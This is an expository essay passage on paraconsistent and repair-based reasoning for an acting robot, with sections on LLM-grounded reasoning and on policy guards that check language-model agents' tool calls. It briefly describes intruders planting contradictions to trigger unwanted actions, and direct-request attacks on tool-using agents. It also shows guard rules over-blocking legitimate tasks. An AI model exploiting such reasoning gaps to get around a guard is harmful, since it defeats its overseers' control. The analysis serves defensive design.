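Alan Anderson and Belnap instead objected to explosion mainly because the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion. In the relevance logics they developed, P → Q can be a logical truth only if P and Q share a letter, which rules out (Open ∧ ¬Open) → Should(cut_power). Belnap's four-valued logic is the part of these systems whose sentences contain no conditionals.

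Shapiro gives a programmer's reason for the restriction, which he and Mitchell Wand put forward in 1976. A conditional P → Q also serves as advice to a program to check P when it needs to find out whether Q is true. This advice is poor if P is irrelevant to Q, and worst if P is a contradiction.

Relevance logics also distinguish two kinds of "or", and the logic of Martins and Shapiro's program has rules for both. The ordinary kind allows disjunction introduction but not disjunctive syllogism. The stronger kind allows disjunctive syllogism, but a reasoner can introduce it only after establishing that if either part is false, the other is true. Someone who remembers driving home with their keys can use the stronger "or" to say that the keys are in the coat or the car. A robot can't use it for "Open or Should(cut_power)" if its only reason for that statement is the camera's report.

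Newton da Costa, in Brazil, wanted to stay closer to classical logic. His approach led to systems in which a sentence can carry a mark of consistency, written ◦. Open and ¬Open do not entail everything, but ◦Open, Open and ¬Open together do. In ordinary cases, the mark restores the inference the robot lost. Suppose the robot has Open, ◦Open and ¬Open ∨ Should(enter). If ¬Open holds, Should(enter) follows by explosion. The only other case is that Should(enter) itself holds, so the robot can prove Should(enter) and may enter.

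If ¬Open then appears in the log and nobody removes the mark, the robot can prove that it should cut the power. Somebody therefore has to decide which sentences to mark. A program could mark a sentence after searching for contradictions, but if the search missed one, the robot could still prove anything. An intruder could also cause this explosion just by contradicting a marked sentence.

In C₁, the first of da Costa's systems, it is easy to add the consistency mark by accident, because ◦P is shorthand for ¬(P ∧ ¬P). If someone typed the seemingly harmless sentence "it is not the case that the door is both open and not open", they would mark Open as consistent, and the two reports would then entail everything. In LP that sentence is a logical truth, so adding it doesn't cause explosion.

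Da Costa defined a hierarchy of systems, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each weaker than the one before. *Efficient Decision Procedures for RNmatrix Semantics* (2026) describes each successive system as tolerating a greater "depth" of contradiction before it collapses. In C₂, for example, the harmless-looking sentence would not cause explosion in the robot's knowledge base unless someone also typed that this sentence and its negation are not both true.

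Adding a mark to Belnap's logic has the same effect. Middelburg can define one because his language includes a sentence that is always false. When Open is b, ◦Open is f, so giving b to every letter no longer makes every stored sentence designated. The containment guarantee therefore does not cover a knowledge base that uses the mark.

### Curry's paradox

So far, every route to an unwanted action has involved a contradiction. If the robot's language can express claims about its own sentences, the robot can also reach such an action without using negation.

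Suppose the language has names for its sentences and lets the robot exchange any sentence P for "P is true" and back. An engineer might want this so that the robot can store general statements such as "everything the caretaker types is true". Now consider the following sentence, called C:

If C is true, then Should(cut_power).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) sets out the argument, which goes back to work the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. It applies to the robot as follows.

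1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what C states holds: if C is true, then Should(cut_power).
3. By modus ponens from lines 1 and 2, Should(cut_power). This still depends on the supposition.
4. Without the supposition, therefore: if C is true, then Should(cut_power).
5. Line 4 is C itself, so C is true.
6. By modus ponens from lines 4 and 5, Should(cut_power).

The argument requires only that the language contain C, not that anyone has asserted it or that the robot believes it, and a similar sentence exists for every other action. A consistency check might not help either, because the equivalence between "C is true" and C contains no negation and so, like the airport premises, is consistent by itself.

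The argument is closely related to Löb's theorem, which leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the five. Leon Henkin, who refereed Löb's paper, noticed that its method of proof also yields this paradox.

A logic can block the argument by giving up modus ponens or contraction. Contraction is the principle that if P leads to "if P, then Q", then "if P, then Q" holds without P as a premise. The argument above relies on contraction in the step from line 2 to line 4, which uses the supposition twice.

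Many paraconsistent logics do not block the argument because they keep both principles. Da Costa's systems keep them because both belong to his negation-free logic. Middelburg's conditional, which allowed the robot to enter the room, does not block the argument either. If Should(cut_power) were not designated, C could not have any value, because the conditional would have the undesignated value of Should(cut_power) if C were designated and would be t if C were undesignated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox*, the main relevance logics, E and R, also fail to block the argument, as does RWX, although RWX lacks contraction.

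LP does block the argument if its only conditional is ¬P ∨ Q. Modus ponens is then invalid, so C can be b while Should(cut_power) is f. The same invalidity that stopped the robot at an open door protects it here. Priest and the philosopher Jc Beall have also developed theories that keep modus ponens but use a conditional without contraction. Solving this version of the paradox may not be enough for an agent that also reasons about which arguments are valid, because *Two Flavors of Curry's Paradox* (Murzi and Beall, 2013) describes a second version, about validity, that a solution to the first does not automatically solve.

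An engineer can also keep classical logic and restrict what the robot can say about truth. Alfred Tarski arranged languages in levels, where each language can describe as true only sentences from lower levels. The robot then could not write C. This seems the better choice for a mail robot, which has little need to discuss its own sentences.

### Working while a fault remains

The practical argument for tolerating contradictions is that removing them takes time. Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, quotes the computer scientist Arnon Avron's version of this argument to criticize it. Avron argued that a knowledge base drawn from several sources may well be contradictory. Even if someone should eventually make it consistent, doing so reliably may take a while, and the knowledge base has to keep working in the meantime. If people update it often, it may always need a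 logic that tolerates contradictions.

Tolerance also protects against contradictions that nobody has found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no general procedure is certain to remove them all, so a program needs a way to keep hidden ones from producing false answers. Some inconsistencies may be reasonable. An author can have good evidence for every claim in a book and still believe that the book contains an error. Similarly, an engineer who has written three thousand rules might add "at least one of these rules is false". In classical logic, that addition would make every action provable.

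Slater replies that a sentence and its negation are contradictory only if the "not" is classical. If the source meant something weaker, there was never a contradiction. If it meant classical negation, everything follows from the contradiction, and a logic that blocks this distorts the data. He also suggests that a system could store the fact that a certain source claims P. Conflicting claims would then be no more contradictory than two people disagreeing.

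Storing the source is good practice, as the discussion of belief revision showed. But the robot can't act until it concludes that the door is open or that it isn't, and the conflict returns when it draws that conclusion. The charge of distortion is less convincing. Belnap's values record what the robot has heard, so an engineer can use them and still hold that a real door is never both open and not open. Because the reports cannot both be true, the robot has reason to distrust one of them, but no reason to cut the power.

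A more serious complaint is that these logics are too weak, since the robot could not enter even when all its information was consistent. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, are an attempt to fix this. They treat sentences as consistent until a contradiction turns up. The robot always uses a weak paraconsistent logic, but it may also apply disjunctive syllogism provisionally. It withdraws the conclusion if the sentence involved turns out to be contradictory. It would therefore conclude Should(enter) from the camera's report alone, then withdraw that conclusion after the log's report.

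Under the act rule, withdrawal may come too late. The encyclopedia has an example with five premises, which we can adapt to a door:

- Sealed
- ¬Sealed ∨ Bolted
- ¬Bolted ∨ Locked
- ¬Locked
- Locked ∨ Should(enter)

The robot may begin with the last two sentences and conclude Should(enter). Later it derives Bolted from the first two, and then Locked from the third. This contradicts ¬Locked, so it withdraws Should(enter), although it has received no new information. By then it may already have walked into the door. In an adaptive logic, a conclusion is final only if no later step of the reasoning would defeat it, and a robot often cannot tell in advance which conclusions are final.

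Critics can also object that a robot that copes with contradictions hides them from the people who should fix them. Shapiro answers that the value b is itself a sign of a problem to resolve, unless the sentence is true in one context and false in another. A program can list every sentence with that value and send the list to the engineer, which works for direct conflicts such as the two reports. The robot still has to search for contradictions that take longer to derive, as with truth maintenance, but an incomplete search no longer puts every action at risk.

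### A language model as the source of facts

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its facts from a language model. A separate program does the reasoning. When it needs the value of a simple sentence, it asks the model, in separate prompts, whether it can verify the sentence and whether it can refute it. The four possible combinations of answers correspond to Belnap's values. A further value covers failures to answer, which never occurred in their tests. The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

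The program runs each query several times and stores the majority answer, so that a value cannot change during a proof. It uses a paraconsistent logic called analytic containment, which also lacks the law of excluded middle.

They first tested the pair of questions without the reasoning program. Six models judged proposed answers to 400 questions from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, with half the answers correct and half incorrect. The two-question method scored about 0.06 higher on macro F1 than simply asking whether an answer was true. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. The two-question method took roughly twice as much time and computation, and it gave no verdict in almost half the cases, usually because the model both verified and refuted the answer. The comparison favors the new method because the simpler one had to judge every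 case, including the hard ones.

The models often contradicted themselves. On SimpleQA with one type of prompt, the GPT models verified and also refuted 59% of the answers, and the Claude models about 20%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best, so these rates may not apply to current models.

The second test used the whole system on a knowledge base about medicines, with 28 rules and 200 facts. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, including the rule that benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) are not addictive. The program derived 712 further sentences and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts between the knowledge base and the model, including conflicts over all 25 claims that an opioid is not addictive and 11 claims that a beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable, whereas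 a classical reasoner that accepted both sides of any one conflict could have proved any statement. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the system can keep contradictions from spreading and that the conflicts help people find bad rules. It is weaker evidence about real medical databases, because the researchers planted the errors and chose well-known drugs. They leave a direct comparison with classical reasoning to future work.

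The system also shows why containing a contradiction is not enough for an agent that acts. When it finds a conflict, it keeps both sides and still applies its rules to the side that the knowledge base supports. If someone added a rule that doctors may prescribe any non-addictive drug without a time limit, the system would derive that they may prescribe Valium without one, even though the model had refuted the claim that Valium is not addictive.

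In the paper's title, "sound and complete" describes the reasoning program. Allen and colleagues prove that inferences valid in analytic containment remain valid when a language model supplies the values of the simple sentences. This is because the model's answers, once stored, are one assignment of values, and a valid inference works under every assignment. Allen and colleagues state explicitly that the result does not concern the quality of those answers. If the model wrongly confirms that a drug is safe for people with asthma, the program can reason soundly from that answer to the conclusion that a doctor may prescribe it.

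## Acting only when no part of the knowledge base disagrees

The robot can also keep both reports about the door, reason classically from consistent parts of its knowledge base, and act only on conclusions that all these parts support. Rescher and Manor (1970) developed this kind of inference in *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises* and discussed contradictory reports as one application.

The method starts by forming every repair, meaning every largest possible consistent subset of the knowledge base. It accepts a sentence if each repair entails it. Rescher and Manor call such a sentence an inevitable consequence, and they call a sentence that follows from at least one repair a weak consequence. They thought the weak consequences too broad, because they can contradict each other, and the inevitable ones too narrow. Much of their paper therefore deals with ways of preferring some repairs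 to others. For an agent that wants every repair to agree, the act rule becomes:

If every repair of the knowledge base proves Should(a), perform a.

The door example has two repairs. Each contains both of the engineer's rules and one of the two reports.

| | Proved with Open | Proved with ¬Open | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should(enter) | yes | no | no |
| Should(wait) | no | yes | no |
| Should(enter) ∨ Should(wait) | yes | yes | yes |
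| Should(cut_power) | no | no | no |

The robot can still conclude the "or" sentence because each repair proves one half of it. But the sentence doesn't determine which action to take, so the robot needs its fallback.

The method also prevents the power cut in the room with the electric lock, where the stored rules mention cutting the power. Neither repair contains both reports, so neither yields both Occupied and Locked. Unlike Belnap's four values, the method doesn't require the robot to use a weaker logic. The only repair of a consistent knowledge base is the knowledge base itself, so a robot with only the camera's report still walks through the open door.

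The protection depends on forming the repairs correctly. If the robot had stored Occupied and Locked while answering earlier questions, both repairs would contain them and would prove Should(cut_power). If the program stops searching before it finds the contradiction, it will treat the whole inconsistent knowledge base as its only repair, and explosion will again let it prove any statement.

### A charger in either bay

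A more cautious method uses only the sentences that all repairs share. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, show that a sentence belongs to every repair if and only if it belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset. The method therefore amounts to setting aside every sentence involved in a contradiction and reasoning from the rest.

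In the door example, the two rules remain and still entail Should(enter) ∨ Should(wait), so both methods give the same result. They give different results if the robot has contradictory reports about where it is:

- InBay(1) (from a ceiling camera)
- InBay(2) (from the robot's wheel sensors)
- The robot is not in both bays.
- InBay(1) → AtCharger
- InBay(2) → AtCharger
- AtCharger → Should(plug_in)

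Suppose the engineer trusts the rules, so a repair may drop reports but not rules. One repair keeps InBay(1) and the other keeps InBay(2). AtCharger follows from each repair, so a robot that acts on what follows from every repair plugs itself in. But neither report is in both repairs, and the rules alone allow the robot to be in the corridor. A robot that uses only the sentences common to both repairs therefore can't prove AtCharger.

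The first robot's conclusion is useful, but it depends on at least one report being right. Repairs drop as little as possible, so each one here keeps one sensor's report. If glare has made the camera's report wrong and the wheels have also slipped, the robot may be in the corridor, and the conclusion would then be false even though every repair supports it. This matters little for plugging in, because the robot will only fail to find a socket. For an action that is harder to reverse, the engineer could require a proof that uses only sentences found in every repair.

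Preferring some stored facts over others can make more conclusions follow from every repair. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) gives an example in which the data describe the same animal as a boa, a rattlesnake and a mammal. Not every ordinary repair entails that it is a snake, because some keep "mammal". If a program builds repairs by adding the preferred facts first, only two remain, one with "boa" and one with "rattlesnake". Both entail that the animal is a snake, but the facts they share do not.

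### What agreement costs to compute

One repair that doesn't prove a conclusion is enough to show that not every repair supports it. But confirming that a given set is such a repair takes further consistency tests, each of which is an NP-complete problem. In propositional logic, deciding whether every repair entails a sentence is therefore harder still. Cayrol, Lagasquie-Schiex and Schiex (1996), in *Non-monotonic reasoning*, classify it as Π₂ᵖ-complete, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Using only the sentences common to all repairs is no easier in general, because the program must identify which sentences belong to some minimal inconsistent subset.

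The two methods differ in difficulty in more restricted languages. DL-Lite is a family of simple languages for querying large collections of facts using general rules. Researchers usually treat the rules as correct and look for errors in the facts, as in the charger example. They then study how the difficulty grows with the number of facts when the rules and the question are fixed.

| | Propositional logic | Basic DL-Lite, as the facts increase |
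|---|---|---|
| Every repair entails the sentence | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| The common sentences entail it | Π₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial time |

Checking whether every repair agrees is coNP-complete even for the simplest version of DL-Lite, according to the survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025). This means that the problem is among the hardest of those whose "no" answers are quick to verify. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) gives the same classification for questions about a single object, such as whether a particular animal is a snake.

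The facts common to every repair are easier to find because a contradiction in basic DL-Lite never involves more than two facts. With 1,000 facts, a program has to test at most 499,500 pairs, and it can then discard every fact that conflicts with another. This shortcut doesn't help a program that accepts only conclusions supported by every repair, because the number of repairs still doubles with each independent conflict, and each repair might support the conclusion for a different reason. According to the survey, even finding the common facts becomes intractable in more expressive languages.

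A robot can combine the methods. If the common facts prove Should(a), every repair proves it too, and the robot can act. Bienvenu and Bourgaux note that checking whether at least one repair proves a sentence is also tractable in this setting, so the robot can quickly reject any action that no repair supports. It needs the slower test of whether every repair proves Should(a) only when some repair proves it but the common facts don't. If the robot runs out of time on that test, it can treat the action as not accepted, provided that refusing is safe.

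### Choosing actions by query

Knowledge and action bases apply these ideas to programs that act repeatedly. Each has a DL-Lite knowledge base and a list of rules that each pair a query with an action. If the query has an answer, the program may carry out the action, which changes the stored facts. Once the knowledge base contains a contradiction, an ordinary query is useless because it returns every possible combination of the objects in the data (Calvanese, Montali and Santoso, 2015, *Verification of Generalized Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)*). Any rule whose query contained no "not" would then allow its action on every combination.

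The original systems avoided this by refusing any action that would make the facts inconsistent. Suppose a mail robot's delivery action adds Delivered(parcel), but the engineer forgot to have it delete OnBoard(parcel), and a rule forbids a parcel from being both. The robot could then never deliver anything. Calvanese, Kharlamov and colleagues (2013), in *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)*, allow the action and add a step that restores consistency. One version of this step picks a single repair, so the parcel is recorded as either delivered or on board. The other keeps only the facts common to all repairs, so the robot has no record of where the parcel is.

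Calvanese and colleagues mainly want to verify whole runs in advance. One of their example properties is that every student who ever appears in the data can still graduate, whichever repairs the program picks along the way. An engineer might similarly want to show that the robot can always deliver every parcel it takes on board. No program can check such properties for every knowledge and action base, or even always determine whether a particular fact will ever become true. But verification is possible if there is a fixed limit on how many different objects appear in a run, and in the standard case it then takes at most exponential time. No program can always determine whether such a limit exists, so Calvanese and colleagues use a simpler test that looks for cycles in which actions could keep introducing new objects. Any system that passes the test has a limit, although some systems with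 a limit fail it.

They also consider leaving the contradictory facts in place and answering each query from the repairs, which is closest to Rescher and Manor's method. They report that their decidability and complexity results also hold for this approach. An engineer who chose this design could therefore verify the robot's behavior over time as well as each decision, to the extent that the model describes the building correctly.

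Requiring all repairs to agree can make an agent less cautious when a query contains "not". Suppose a rule lets a robot cut the power if the knowledge base does not establish that the room is occupied. If one report says that someone is inside and another denies it, the repairs disagree, so the knowledge base does not establish that the room is occupied, and the rule lets the robot cut the power. The rule should instead require every repair to prove that the room is empty.

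### Proof without a counterproof

A simpler rule does without repairs:

If the knowledge base proves Should(a) and does not prove ¬Should(a), perform a.

With a complete classical prover, requiring that the knowledge base not also prove the opposite conclusion amounts to a consistency check. The requirement makes no difference if the knowledge base is consistent, and it blocks every action if the knowledge base is inconsistent. A dispute about one door would stop the robot from charging its battery. An intruder who contradicts the camera can no longer make the robot cut the power, but can stop it from acting at all. If the robot instead required every repair to agree, the intruder could block only actions that depend on the disputed door.

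A real prover has to stop searching at some point, and it may find only one of the two proofs. A prover that checks every proof up to a fixed length avoids this problem for actions that no stored sentence mentions. If no premise contains Should(cut_power), replacing it with ¬Should(cut_power) throughout a proof gives a counterproof of the same length, so the prover finds both or neither. A prover with a time limit, however, might find the proof and run out of time before it reaches the counterproof.

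If a stored rule does mention the action, the proof can be much shorter than the counterproof. In the version of the electric lock example where the log contains Sealed, Should(cut_power) has a proof of nine lines. The rules include reasons for cutting the power but none against it, so ¬Should(cut_power) follows only by explosion, and any proof of it uses the chain of 20 rules from Sealed to ¬Open. A prover limited to 18 lines finds the proof but not the counterproof, so the robot cuts the power.

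The set-of-support strategy causes the same failure even with the plain reports Open and ¬Open. The prover derives Should(cut_power) in five steps. To look for ¬Should(cut_power), it negates the query to get Should(cut_power) and finds no clause to combine it with. The search ends immediately, and the robot treats the lack of a counterproof as permission to cut the power.

Benferhat and colleagues study a better version of the rule, in which the agent accepts a conclusion if some consistent subset of its knowledge base proves it and no consistent subset proves its negation. This rule blocks the power cut in both versions of the lock example, because every argument for cutting the power needs both reports, and the two reports can be in the same consistent subset only if some rule in the chain is missing from that subset. In the Sealed version, the engineer has to treat the rules as fixed to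 exclude that case.

The rule is less cautious than requiring every repair to support an action. In the door example, it accepts both Should(enter) and Should(wait) because the knowledge base contains no argument against either, so the robot may walk into a closed door. If the engineer adds that entering and waiting are never both advisable, each report provides an argument against the action the other supports, and the robot does neither.

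Conflicts among three conclusions are harder to prevent. Suppose contradictory reports place the robot in three different bays, each report is a reason to switch on that bay's socket, and a rule forbids having all three sockets on because that would overload the circuit. A consistent argument can use only one of the reports, so no argument can show that two sockets should be on and the third should therefore stay off. The agent accepts all three recommendations and overloads the circuit. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, notes that this kind of inference avoids only explicit contradictions between a sentence and its negation, whereas the conclusions that every repair supports are always consistent together.

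Benferhat and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend that a system show its argument with each answer so that a user can decide which conclusions to accept together, but a robot with an act rule has no such user. The extra test also makes inference computationally harder. Cayrol and colleagues place it one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than inference that requires every repair to agree.

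### Evaluating fixed rules

An engineer can also have a separate program check a fixed list of conditions each time the robot proposes an action, rather than letting the robot derive its permission by searching for a proof that the action is advisable.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such a program for language-model agents that use tools, for example to issue refunds or change flight bookings. The agent proposes a call to a tool, and LeanGuard checks it against a policy written in the proof assistant Lean. It allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

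- At least one permit applies to the call.
- Every applicable requirement is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- The evaluation produces no error, such as one caused by missing data.

The mail robot might have a permit to enter when the camera reports an open door and a prohibition on entering when the log reports a closed one. Given both reports, both rules apply, so the program blocks entry. It also blocks cutting the power, because no permit covers that. The contradiction can't justify unrelated actions, because the program only checks whether each condition is true of the recorded data and never derives anything from two conflicting results.

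However, fixed rules do not make the data reliable. If the engineer wrote a permit to cut the power when the camera shows that the room is occupied and the log shows that the door is locked, the contradictory reports would still satisfy the permit.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal policy, including its conditions about earlier events. Lean checks this proof when an engineer builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to prove anything while the agent is working. The proof guarantees that the agent never does anything the policy forbids only if LeanGuard receives accurate information about the environment and every call with consequences passes through it. A language model drafted the formal policies and people corrected them, but the proofs would not reveal any remaining mismatch with the original written rules.

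The researchers tested LeanGuard on simulated customer-service tasks, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something. With it, they made none. The theorem predicts this, because the researchers used the same Lean policy to decide which calls were forbidden. For a more independent measure, they had a language model judge the agents by the original written rules. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard, and 6.5% with LeanGuard explaining its refusals to the agent. The judge made mistakes, so these figures are rough.

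The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, a significant drop (p = 0.007). When it named the violated rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, not significantly different from the result without it (p = 0.21). Explained refusals therefore reduced task completion little, if at all, here, probably in part because the agent could often ask the customer for confirmation or look something up and then try again.

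### When refusing is dangerous

Success on legitimate tasks fell much more in a second test, which measured resistance to attacks. Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents to read data but not to change it. Attacks in which the user directly told the agent to do something harmful succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, while success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard blocked the agent even from registering patients. In telecommunications, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%. The strict permissions, rather than the method of checking them, were therefore the main cause of the drop.

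Rules can also block actions by mistake. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a similar program. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. No conversation could have got past this rule. Another rule blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in recorded runs that had completed their tasks. The researchers found the first kind of fault by analyzing the rules and the second by replaying old conversations. An engineer could test a robot's rules in the same two ways before using them.

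In customer service, a refusal to act usually causes a delay, but a robot may be in a situation where doing nothing causes harm. Suppose a motion sensor reports somebody in the room with the electric lock, while the camera and the log still give conflicting reports about the door. The repair with the log's report, in which somebody is locked in, proves Should(cut_power), but the repair with the camera's report does not. So the robot leaves the power on, and if the log is right, the person stays locked in.

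The act rule can select no action even when every repair entails that the robot should not stay where it is. Suppose the fire alarm goes off while the robot is standing in a fire door, which cannot close until the robot moves. One sensor reports fire ahead and another reports no fire. The robot should reverse if there is fire ahead and go forward if there isn't. Every repair entails ¬Should(stay) and that the robot should reverse or go forward. But no single direction follows from every repair, so the act rule selects no action and the robot stays in the doorway.

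The engineer can avoid this by treating "stay" as an action that needs justification, and by giving the robot less specific actions that every repair can support. With the rule Alarm → Should(clear_doorway), both repairs support clearing the doorway, and a separate program can choose the direction, perhaps back the way the robot came. Research on shields takes a related approach, in which a monitor can replace an unsafe action with a safe one instead of only blocking it. Using a less specific action works only if the engineer can find one that is acceptable whichever report is true. Calling a guard would be acceptable in the case of the person who may be locked in, but it would not be enough when the robot is standing in the fire door, because the door would stay open until the guard arrived.
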